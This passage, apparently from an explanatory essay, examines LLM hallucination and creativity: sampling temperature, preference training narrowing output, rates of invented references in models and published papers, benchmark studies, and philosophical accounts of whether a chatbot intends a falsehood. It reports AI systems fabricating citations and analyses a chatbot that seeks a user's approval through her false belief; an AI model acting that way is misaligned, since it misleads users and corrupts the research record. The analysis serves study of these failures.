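Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model that responds well to a stated penalty might still guess in a normal conversation. It would have to infer from the question that a wrong capacity for a lift matters more than a wrong guess about an acronym.

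### What temperature changes

Developers can also change a model's output without changing its parameters, by adjusting the sampling step. The network gives each possible next token a score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature t, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σ exp(zⱼ / t)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

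| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 reduces the chance of an error from 49% to 13% if the first token begins the true answer and the others begin false ones. But if the first token begins a false answer and the second begins the true one, the same change raises the probability of the false answer from 51% to 87%, because a lower temperature favours the most likely token and never changes the order of the tokens.

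Temperature also affects whether a model declines to answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of an unanswerable question, the best answering token is about 26 times as likely as the best declining token at a temperature of 1. That ratio would rise to about 665 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to about 5 at a temperature of 2. In this case a low temperature, which users often choose for factual work, would make "I don't know" less likely.

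Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the common view that temperature controls creativity in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*. They used Llama 2-Chat, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept the prompt fixed ("Write a story.") and generated 100 stories across seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2. They then used a computer to compare these stories with the one the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. In a separate experiment, human readers judged stories for novelty, coherence, cohesion and typicality (how much a text resembles a normal story).

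Stories written at higher temperatures tended to be slightly more novel and, more clearly, less coherent. Temperature had no relationship with cohesion or typicality. The computer analysis also gave little sign that a high temperature led the model to kinds of story it would not otherwise write.

The formula helps to explain why novelty and incoherence rise together. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the temperature and the difference between their scores. Raising the temperature therefore makes an inspired word and a nonsensical word with the same low score more likely by exactly the same amount. Random sampling can produce unusual text, but it does not favour the good over the bad.

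The experiment used one model, Llama 2-Chat, and one very short prompt. The researchers restricted each choice to the 50 most probable tokens because the text otherwise deteriorates quickly. The model had also been through preference training, which may have reduced how much variety a higher temperature could add.

### How preference training narrows output

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers then adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely, which can make its replies less varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data for this stage, attributes this loss of variety to training objectives that concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred replies.

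The preferences of the people who compare the replies may be part of the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer text to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons does not remove it, because even a perfect record of people's preferences would include the bias.

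A simplified calculation shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. A common form of preference training rewards the model for replies people like and penalises it for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution gives a reply y with reward r(y) a probability proportional to

p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose several replies are equally good, but people's taste for the familiar adds α × log p_old(y) to the reward. The new probability of each reply is proportional to p_old(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3, and three equally good jokes that started with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%.

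This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to a third for whole replies. Raising the ordinary temperature afterwards does not simply undo it, because that makes the choice of every token more random, including the tokens that keep the grammar and plot intact.

Not all post-training narrows output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Depending on the model and the data, the model's output could be less or more varied than the examples, and fine-tuning could bring the variety closer to the target in either case. The loss of variety therefore probably results from what developers reward, which they can change. The survey on alignment tuning describes a method called CRPO that explicitly rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. If such training made a model more original,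 the training would have selected for that originality.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no new training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the probabilities the model wrote. A request for a single joke tends to produce the most typical one, but the list should also include some less typical jokes.

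*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found little advantage in Verbalized Sampling over asking for many answers at once. It measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions each method covered. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary request for many answers covered 92.8%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may therefore come from requesting a list, which lets the model see what it has already written and avoid repeating it, and asking for probabilities may add little.

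Both methods show that a model can still produce the less typical answers after preference training. It seldom does so when asked for a single answer.

### Different models, similar ideas

Models from different companies also tend to produce the same ideas. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that gave models a test asking for words as unrelated to one another as possible. More than 90% of the models' sets of answers included "ocean".

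Patel and colleagues at Duke University examined whether this similarity is increasing. They gave the same prompts to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set of prompts was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard psychological test of divergent thinking that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The other was Infinity-Chat100, a collection of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They set the temperature to 1 throughout, so differences in temperature cannot explain the results.

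A separate program turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers measured the distance between two responses, x and y, as

d = 1 − cos(x, y)

This measure is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and larger when they differ more in meaning. They divided the models into nine groups by release date and compared models from different providers within each group, always on the same prompt.

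On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real requests it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

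The trend on the Alternate Uses Task seems real, but its cause is unclear. Newer models differ from older ones in their data and architecture as well as their post-training, and some companies train their models on other models' output. Patel and colleagues took only one response per model and prompt, and they represented each list of uses as a whole. If newer models write longer lists, for instance, that alone might make the lists more similar. Patel and colleagues recommend further checks on length and wording.

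They also suggest that models are becoming less creative, which goes beyond what they measured. If every model proposed the same use for a hammer, the distance between their answers would be zero, however creative the idea was. Their results are better evidence that people who consult different models get less variety than they used to, though someone who asks only one model might not notice any change.

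### How often current models hallucinate

Some well-known kinds of hallucination have become rare in the newest models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a post from Stanford University, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and estimated how much of each original effect remained. They count a finding as expired if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less.

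By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. One of the expired findings concerns invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation.

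A finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in individual models, and some models still fabricate references. Hallucinations about specialised subjects and invented names of software packages had only weakened. One of the three effects that grew stronger was a lack of variety, with newer models even worse than older ones at producing evenly distributed random numbers. One would expect this if post-training concentrates probability on a few typical outputs, but Queen and Zou's result doesn't establish the cause.

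The Stanford analysis has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report by *Nature*'s journalists. An earlier study, *GhostCite* (2026), found much higher rates. According to a ZDNet Korea report produced partly with AI tools, the researchers had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 areas of computer science. The share that did not exist ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, with 22% for Claude 4 and 51% for GPT-5.

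That study tested older models than GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may account for much of the difference. Its task was probably harder too. Almost 99% of the citations dated 2025 were false, perhaps because the models had seen few or no mentions of such recent papers in training. A low rate on the 2023 prompts therefore does not guarantee a low rate for very recent or specialised work.

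Results on plain factual questions were less favourable in Kalai and colleagues' tests of February 2026. The four models answered between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when no penalty was mentioned. SimpleQA contains many obscure questions, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice-president, so these figures overstate how often users meet errors in ordinary conversation. Developers have since released newer models. Still, the results show that leading models were often wrong about obscure facts at the start of 2026, and that their error rates depended greatly on how readily they declined to answer.

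### Invented references in published papers

Invented references became more common in scientific papers between January 2023 and March 2026, according to a *PNAS* study reported by the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova. A team from the United States and Finland checked the references in half a million papers from that period and found more than 1,100 that were probably fake.

A larger audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered 2.47 million biomedical papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The team found about 4 such references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references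 the team checked were fabricated, though they all closely matched the paper's subject. The researchers suspect language models but do not rule out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers.

Yian Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate a far higher rate. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including many preprints, and estimate that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Dividing that number by all the papers in their sample, not only those from 2025, gives a minimum of 590 per 10,000 papers. The other two studies found about 22 and 16 fabricated references per 10,000 papers over their whole periods.

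Differences in method may explain some of this gap. According to preLights' summary of the preprint (2026), some references had untraceable titles even before language models existed, so Yin and colleagues had to establish a baseline for such errors. Yin's team estimated the increase statistically, whereas Topaz's team counted individual references it had flagged. Both teams found that the problem is growing, but its size remains very uncertain.

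The rise in fake references in published papers is compatible with Queen and Zou's finding that new models rarely invent references. The number of fake references depends on how often models invent them and on how many people use models to find sources. If the share of invented references fell from 55% to 5%, but people requested thirty times as many references, the number of invented ones would still nearly triple. According to UA.News, Topaz also notes that many authors do not use the newest models.

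Whether a fabricated reference reaches print also depends on whether anyone checks it. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers had inserted a fake citation, which passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. Other errors spread by copying. *GhostCite* found the same incorrect reference in up to 16 separate papers, so a single mistake can recur in the literature without a model producing it again.

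Papers also typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, according to The Decoder, so most articles published in early 2026 were submitted in 2025 and reflect the models their authors used then. If the newest models really have almost stopped inventing references, and researchers switch to them, the rate of invented references in journals should start to fall during 2027.

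## Whether creativity and hallucination rise and fall together

A common argument for tolerating hallucinations is that they come from the same source as a model's creativity, so developers can't reduce one without reducing the other. Small image generators provide some support for this, since the same mechanism produces both new combinations of clothing and garments with a third sleeve. The theorems about breadth also describe a trade-off but don't quantify it.

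If the argument is right, changing a model so that it hallucinates less should also make its output less creative. A good test would measure both in the same outputs, before and after the change, and define them so that each could rise or fall. A change that reliably removed false statements and left creativity intact would count against the argument.

Comparing different models is a weaker test. A typist who speeds up makes more mistakes, yet fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled. Similarly, each model could hallucinate more when its output is more creative, even if the most creative models hallucinate least.

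### A mathematical trade-off

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) argues that hallucination and creativity are closely connected. It compares hallucinations to Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, which people at first dismissed as a factual error, and to Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. Neither comparison is convincing. Copernicus was right, so his case shows people mistaking a good idea for an error rather than an error turning out to be creative. Fleming's discovery did begin with an accident, but he also had to recognise that it mattered.

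For language models, the survey relies partly on Altman's remark about hallucination and creativity, which Bown disputed, and partly on a mathematical model. Lee (2023), in *A Mathematical Investigation of Hallucination and Creativity in GPT Models*, defines both behaviours in terms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. He attributes hallucination to the fact that a GPT model must produce some token even when none is very probable. According to *Mathematical Investigation*, a set of slides about the paper, he measures creativity by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1:

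creativity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log |V|

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if every token is equally likely. Lee then combines creativity and hallucination in one objective, where a higher value of the parameter α gives more weight to creativity and less to avoiding hallucination. He proves that there is a trade-off between the two and that some balance is optimal.

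The trade-off depends heavily on how Lee defines creativity. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each of five equally good joke endings a probability of 20%. Its creativity score is about 0.14. If it has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each treated as one token, it scores about 0.51. The formula therefore gives ignorance of a birthday a far higher creativity score than a choice of five good joke endings. Proving that an optimal balance exists also adds little by itself, because almost any smooth trade-off has one.

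In *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, Chakraborty and Masud raise the objection that hidden variables may drive token probabilities, hallucination and creativity alike. The joke and the birthday show how this could happen. The model's probabilities are spread out for the joke because there are several good answers, and for the birthday because the model doesn't know the date. Teaching it the birthday would remove the false dates without removing any jokes.

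Changing the temperature, by contrast, spreads or concentrates the probabilities in both cases at once, so Lee's model describes temperature better than it describes learning. A trade-off produced by temperature doesn't show that every way of reducing hallucination also reduces creativity.

### Three ways to reduce hallucination

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative in general. They tried three methods on five openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

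- In Chain of Verification (CoVe), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and then writes a revised version.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how a program chooses each token. It favours tokens that have become more probable between an earlier layer of the network and the last one.
- Retrieval-augmented generation finds documents related to the request and adds them to the prompt.

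DoLa divides the probability that a model's last layer gives each word by the probability an earlier layer gave it. Suppose the last layer gives "Jeddah" a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Saudi Arabia and "Riyadh" 0.3, while the earlier layer gave them 0.5 and 0.03. The ratios are 1 for Jeddah and 10 for Riyadh, so DoLa would make Riyadh ten times as likely as Jeddah, even though the last layer alone favoured Jeddah.

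Banerjee and colleagues distinguished convergent creativity, solving a problem correctly within its constraints, from divergent creativity, producing different ideas. They measured both with two existing benchmarks. One of these, NeoCoder, contains 199 programming problems, each with up to five forbidden techniques. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass all the tests and avoid the forbidden techniques. Its divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. A program with one new technique out of four scores 0.25.

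In the other benchmark, CS4, a model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of constraints it meets. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats itself by multiplying the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. If these shares are 90%, 95% and 98%, the score is 0.84.

The table gives approximate changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method ("1B" means one billion parameters).

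| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to 12.5% higher for Llama 1B; 2% to 4% higher for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; from 3% lower to 2% higher for Mistral 7B | 5% to 8% higher for Llama 1B and 8B; 2% higher for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | From 5% lower to 3% higher | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so a 12.5% rise would take a score of 0.25 to about 0.28. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any of the methods.

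If all three methods reduced hallucination and the shared-source argument were right, all three should have reduced creativity, but CoVe increased it. However, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure whether the methods reduced hallucination in the programs and stories. They chose the methods because earlier work had found that they made models more factual. The share of correct programs barely changed, so there is little sign that the methods removed errors from the programs. Many of the stories probably contained few factual claims to get wrong.

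The divergent scores also do not measure value. A program can use unusual techniques and fail every test, and a string of random words would score close to 1 on the story measure because it would rarely repeat a sequence. CoVe lets the model rewrite its draft, which alone might explain CoVe's higher scores. Banerjee and colleagues did not test which of CoVe's steps mattered.

Most of the differences are small, and Banerjee and colleagues report averages of three runs without significance tests. For retrieval, they treat changes between −5% and +3% as no effect, but most of DoLa's effects on programs are smaller than that. They suspect that retrieval did little because the problems were written as stories, while the documents were mainly technical tutorials and code.

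### Layers that predict creativity

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa reduces divergent creativity because early layers represent more exploratory ideas, which DoLa subtracts. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a network's internal activity whether a program would be divergently creative. The probes worked better on early layers than on later ones.

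This is weak evidence about where new ideas arise. The researchers gave the model about the first 40% of each program before reading its activity, so the probes might have detected an unusual technique already in that part. The researchers also had too few correct programs to train the probes, so they added some that models had written with CoVe and the other methods. The probes could therefore have learned to recognise traces of those methods.

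In a further experiment, they amplified the five layers that best predicted creativity and suppressed the five that predicted it worst. This raised divergent scores for Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent scores, although they tested only one model on stories. Probes trained on Llama's programs did not work for Qwen-Coder, so the relevant activity seems to differ between models. The experiment is better evidence than the probes alone because it changed the output. It suggests that models can use more unusual techniques without writing fewer correct programs, but they again did not measure hallucination.

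### Good ideas and defective answers

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted both inventive and defective answers. Its benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 tasks in ten fields. One task is to design a way to reduce traffic with quantum levitation. Six models each gave ten short answers to every task, and two AI judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

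An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 each for originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. An answer counted as a "defective hallucination" if, for example, it contained false information, contradicted established science or did not address the task.

The definition of an intelligent hallucination does not require the answer to be false, so an original, valuable and feasible proposal would qualify even if every claim in it were true. In effect, the benchmark counts good ideas and bad answers, whether or not they contain falsehoods. One example proposes roads over which vehicles would hover, but does not assert that such roads exist. One of the defective answers gives advice on working with local governments when the task was to design a levitating transport system, which is irrelevant but not false.

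It is still useful to know whether good ideas and bad answers increase together. These are the results for GPT-4o, based on 1,000 answers in each condition:

| Condition | "Intelligent" | "Defective" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, temperature 1 | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Strict prompt, temperature 0.4 | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| Strict prompt with background information | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Relaxed prompt, temperature 1 | 18.6% | 0.5% |

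Lowering the temperature reduced both good ideas and bad answers in all five models with an adjustable temperature, and adding background information did the same in all six models. This is expected if creativity and hallucination share a source. But the relaxed prompt, which dropped the requirements for feasibility and logical rigour, produced more good ideas and fewer bad answers in all six models. Average feasibility scores fell slightly in every model, but the results are still hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between creativity and error.

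Defective answers were rare, so the changes in their rate are uncertain. For GPT-4o, the relaxed prompt reduced them from 13 to 5 in 1,000. Two of the six models tested also served as the judges. When people checked 600 answers about artificial intelligence, they agreed with 85% of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 96% of the "defective" ones. All 600 answers came from the strict prompt, so the check can't rule out that the judges overrate the bolder answers that a relaxed prompt encourages.

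Yang and colleagues also added examples of good and bad answers to the prompt, updating the examples as the judges scored new answers. Combined with the relaxed prompt, this raised GPT-4o's share of good ideas to 21.1%, with 0.3% defective. They used the same kind of automated scoring to choose the examples and grade the results, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the scoring rather than better ideas.

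Raising one model's temperature produces more good ideas and more defective answers, but across the six models, those with more good ideas tended to give fewer defective answers. With the strict prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had 52.6% good ideas and 1.2% defective answers, while the smaller Qwen model had 5.2% and 8.7%. The rank correlation between the two percentages is about −0.77, though six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

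### Scoring imagination and hallucination together

Some evidence also suggests that false answers have qualities people associate with good writing. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Sui and colleagues, *Confabulation*, which found that confabulated output was more coherent and more like a narrative than true output. Tang's team treats this as an influential argument for a shared mechanism. But an invented answer may be more coherent simply because it doesn't have to fit awkward facts, and a coherent narrative isn't necessarily new.

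To test the connection more directly, Tang and colleagues built Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores imagination and hallucination in the same piece of text. They had 79 models from 18 providers answer each of 80 prompts once, which produced 6,229 usable outputs. A program scored the outputs with fixed formulas instead of an AI judge.

The prompts include rules on what a model may and may not invent. One is for a story about Priya, who must lead visitors out of a building with a broken compass and flickering lights. In the prompt, the marble floor has raised cracks and Priya can remember left and right by touch. One output, in which she uses the cracks as a map, received a top score for imagination and no penalty for unsupported detail. Another prompt is about Otto, who can identify coins by weight. A model wrote that the weight of some coins showed which market stall they came from, and Whiteboard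 counted this as unsupported.

Tang and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of imagination and ten kinds of hallucination, nine of which they used in the main analysis. They calculated a rank correlation across the models between each kind of imagination and each kind of hallucination, using three versions of the scores, which gave 7 × 9 × 3 = 189 correlations. After corrections for multiple testing and other controls, 23 remained significant, and 22 of these were negative. For example, models that wrote more imaginative stories tended to add fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.60 in the simplest version of the scores.

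Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination acts as an "antidote" to hallucination. This is too strong, partly because they define imagination as novelty that the prompt permits. The three versions of the imagination score are:

- raw = a weighted combination of measurements such as rarity and support
- gated = raw × g, where g is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the output respects the prompt's limits
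- residual = gated − β × hallucination score, where β is a fixed number for each type of task

A story can therefore lose imagination points for the same unsupported details that raise its hallucination score. The subtraction in the residual version is meant to remove overlap between the scores, but it can also create a negative correlation. If the imagination and hallucination scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, subtracting half the hallucination score from the imagination score would produce an adjusted score with a correlation of about −0.45 with hallucination.

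Seventeen of the 23 significant correlations come from the gated and residual versions. The six from the raw scores, all between −0.51 and −0.60, are better evidence but less stable. Removing one provider's models could leave as few as one of the six significant. Tang and colleagues also controlled for measurements that fed into both scores, but the strongest correlations involved no such measurements, so the control had almost nothing to remove. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that two separate measurements detect the same fault.

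Some of what Whiteboard counts as hallucination has little to do with false statements. It penalised one model for writing an explanation before a program when the prompt had asked for a single block of structured data. In another task, footsteps leave marks that glow for a minute, and a model suggested security systems that detect the glow. Whiteboard gave this top scores for both imagination and impossible logic, on the grounds that the prompt allowed the glow but not machines that detect it. But an ordinary camera can detect light, so the suggestion seems to follow reasonably from the premise.

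Two people also rated 6,640 outputs for imagination and unsupported content. Their ratings agreed fairly well with Whiteboard's scores on each quality separately. But the correlation between the two qualities across models was only −0.14 in the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), compared with −0.41 in Whiteboard's scores. The human ratings therefore do not confirm the negative relationship, but they also do not suggest that more imaginative models hallucinate much more.

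General ability may explain much of Whiteboard's overall correlation, since a model that follows instructions well would probably do well on both scales. When Tang and colleagues controlled for an estimate of general ability, the correlation shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. However, the estimate was partly based on imagination scores, so controlling for it may have removed some of the relationship they wanted to measure. The 22 negative correlations between particular kinds also survived the same control.

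Tang and colleagues also looked for a kind of hallucination that behaves like useful exploration. Human raters judged whether the task permitted each piece of unsupported content, and they accepted about a fifth of it. The rate varied only from 18.7% to 22.8% between kinds of hallucination, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters were not asked whether the content improved the result, which is a separate question.

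Tang and colleagues' correlations compare different models, although they call the negative relationship a "within-model regularity". When they repeated the test on 43 models with the temperature at 0, the correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72, so random sampling does not seem to produce it, but this test also compared different models. As they acknowledge, finding out whether one behaviour causes the other would require training a model further to reduce a particular kind of hallucination, then testing how its imagination changes.

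## Whether a hallucination can be intended

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a study showing that office plants improve concentration. The chatbot hallucinates one, giving an author, a title, a journal and a year for a study that does not exist. Whether anyone or anything intended this depends partly on what counts as an intention, and the main philosophical accounts set different tests.

### Reasons, plans and predictions

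Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask for the person's reason for doing it. Whether an action is intentional can depend on how it is described. A man sawing a plank can say why he is sawing, but if he doesn't know the plank is Smith's, he has no reason for sawing Smith's plank and so doesn't do that intentionally. In the same way, a chatbot might intentionally give a reference without intentionally giving a false one.

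If asked for its reason, the chatbot may well apologise and say it was trying to help. But that reply is more generated text, and it may have little connection with the process that produced the reference. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, a paper on the philosophy of language, cites an experiment which found that models can report on their own internal states to some extent, but very unreliably.

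Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone acts for a reason only if the reason, a desire combined with a belief, causes the action. To intend the false reference, the chatbot would need something like a desire that the student accept it and a belief that these words would bring that about. The desire and belief would also have to cause the words in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't let go intentionally.

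Something similar could happen in a network. Ferrando and colleagues found that a feature for unfamiliar names seems to interfere with Gemma's recall of facts. A sign of ignorance could therefore cause a wrong answer by disrupting recall, even if it didn't serve as a reason to answer wrongly. An experimenter who finds a signal of falsehood just before a false statement still has to trace how the signal led to the statement.

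In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treated intentions as commitments. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. They look for a ticket and turn down conflicting invitations. A chatbot writes a reference token by token, so one can ask whether it had already settled on the title when it wrote the author's first name.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a similar question about the game of twenty questions. The person who thinks of an object normally sticks to it. If a chatbot plays this role and the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, which would show that it had not committed to the first. Likewise, if regenerating the second half of the reference produces a different title, the chatbot had probably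 not planned to cite the first title. It might still have had a more general plan, such as supplying some reference in the right format.

Daniel Dennett's account is more permissive. He recommends the intentional stance, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. For Dennett, if this is the best way to predict what the system does, there is no deeper question about whether it really has them.

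We can probably best predict a chatbot's answers by assuming that it "wants" to supply whatever looks like a good answer, which covers both its true references and its false ones. If it wanted to mislead people, we would expect false answers even about Michael Jordan's sport, which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right. If it wanted only to tell the truth, we would expect it to decline whenever it could not recall a study. By Dennett's standard, the chatbot would therefore intend to satisfy the request, but not to say something false.

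People adopt the intentional stance very easily, which is a reason to check its predictions. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which viewers of a short animation saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of a few triangles and circles.

### A test for AI systems

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention precisely enough to apply to software. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to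 start the fire even if the car were sure to burn without it.

In simplified notation, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

Here U is the agent's utility, a number measuring how well things turn out by its own standards, and E is the average. The agent follows policy π, π̂ is an alternative it could have followed, and Y is a set of outcomes. Y must also be the smallest set that satisfies the condition. For example, if someone gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and would not give if any of these reasons were missing, they intend all three outcomes. They do not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also starts arriving, because it is not part of the smallest set.

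In the student's case, we can treat the chatbot, for the sake of argument, as an agent that gains 1 point if the student receives a reference that looks suitable, and 0 otherwise. Inventing a reference earns 1 and declining earns 0, but declining would also earn 1 if the student were certain to receive such a reference from somewhere else. The condition therefore holds, and the chatbot intended to supply a reference. If the student were instead certain to believe in the non-existent study whatever the chatbot wrote, declining would still earn 0, so the false belief is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

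The result changes if the point depends on the student's approval, and she approves if and only if she believes the study is real. Guaranteeing her belief would then guarantee the point, so the chatbot would intend her to believe in the study as a means to her approval. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The main question is therefore whether the user's belief is a means to whatever the network is pursuing or only a side effect.

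Even then, the chatbot might not intend her to believe something false. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis doesn't intend this killing, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Similarly, a network that doesn't register that the study is invented could intend the student to believe in the study without intending her to believe a falsehood.

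Researchers can rarely observe an AI system's utility or its picture of the world directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. They guarantee an outcome, and if the system then acts differently, they infer that it had intended that outcome. In one example, a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help.

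The test can mislead, as they show with another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. But the added sentence may have first made clear what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. A test for an intention to deceive would have the same problem, because telling the chatbot that the student already believes in a non-existent study would also alert it to the danger of inventing one.

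Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could attribute intentions to a very wide range of systems, including a thermostat, which stops heating a room that is already warm. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition when the system is "robustly optimal", meaning that it would choose the best available policy under any change to its situation. They suggest that GPT-4 comes close to this. That looks doubtful even for newer models when they decide whether to answer a question. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, with a stated penalty of three points per mistake, four leading models scored lower than they would have by declining every question. Either they were not pursuing the stated score or they were pursuing it badly, and the behavioural test alone cannot distinguish between the two.

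### Developers, training, networks and characters

When people ask whether "the AI" intended a falsehood, they may mean the developer, the training process, the network or the character the network portrays.

Developers certainly have intentions, and they generally want fewer hallucinations, but they know their models will produce some. Lawyers call an effect "indirectly intended" when a person does not want it but knows it is almost certain. In a standard example, which Ward and colleagues repeat, someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. A developer is similarly almost certain that a popular chatbot will invent some references. But unlike the bomber, who knows which passengers will die, the developer cannot predict which student will receive which false reference.

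People can also intend a hallucination directly, as Lindsey and colleagues arguably did when they activated features in Haiku to see whether it would then invent a paper by Josh Batson, which it did.

Training has an objective only in the sense that it is a mathematical procedure for reducing a penalty. The training program contains no representation of the student or her request, and it has usually stopped running long before she makes the request. Training can favour some behaviours over others, but it doesn't intend a particular reply.

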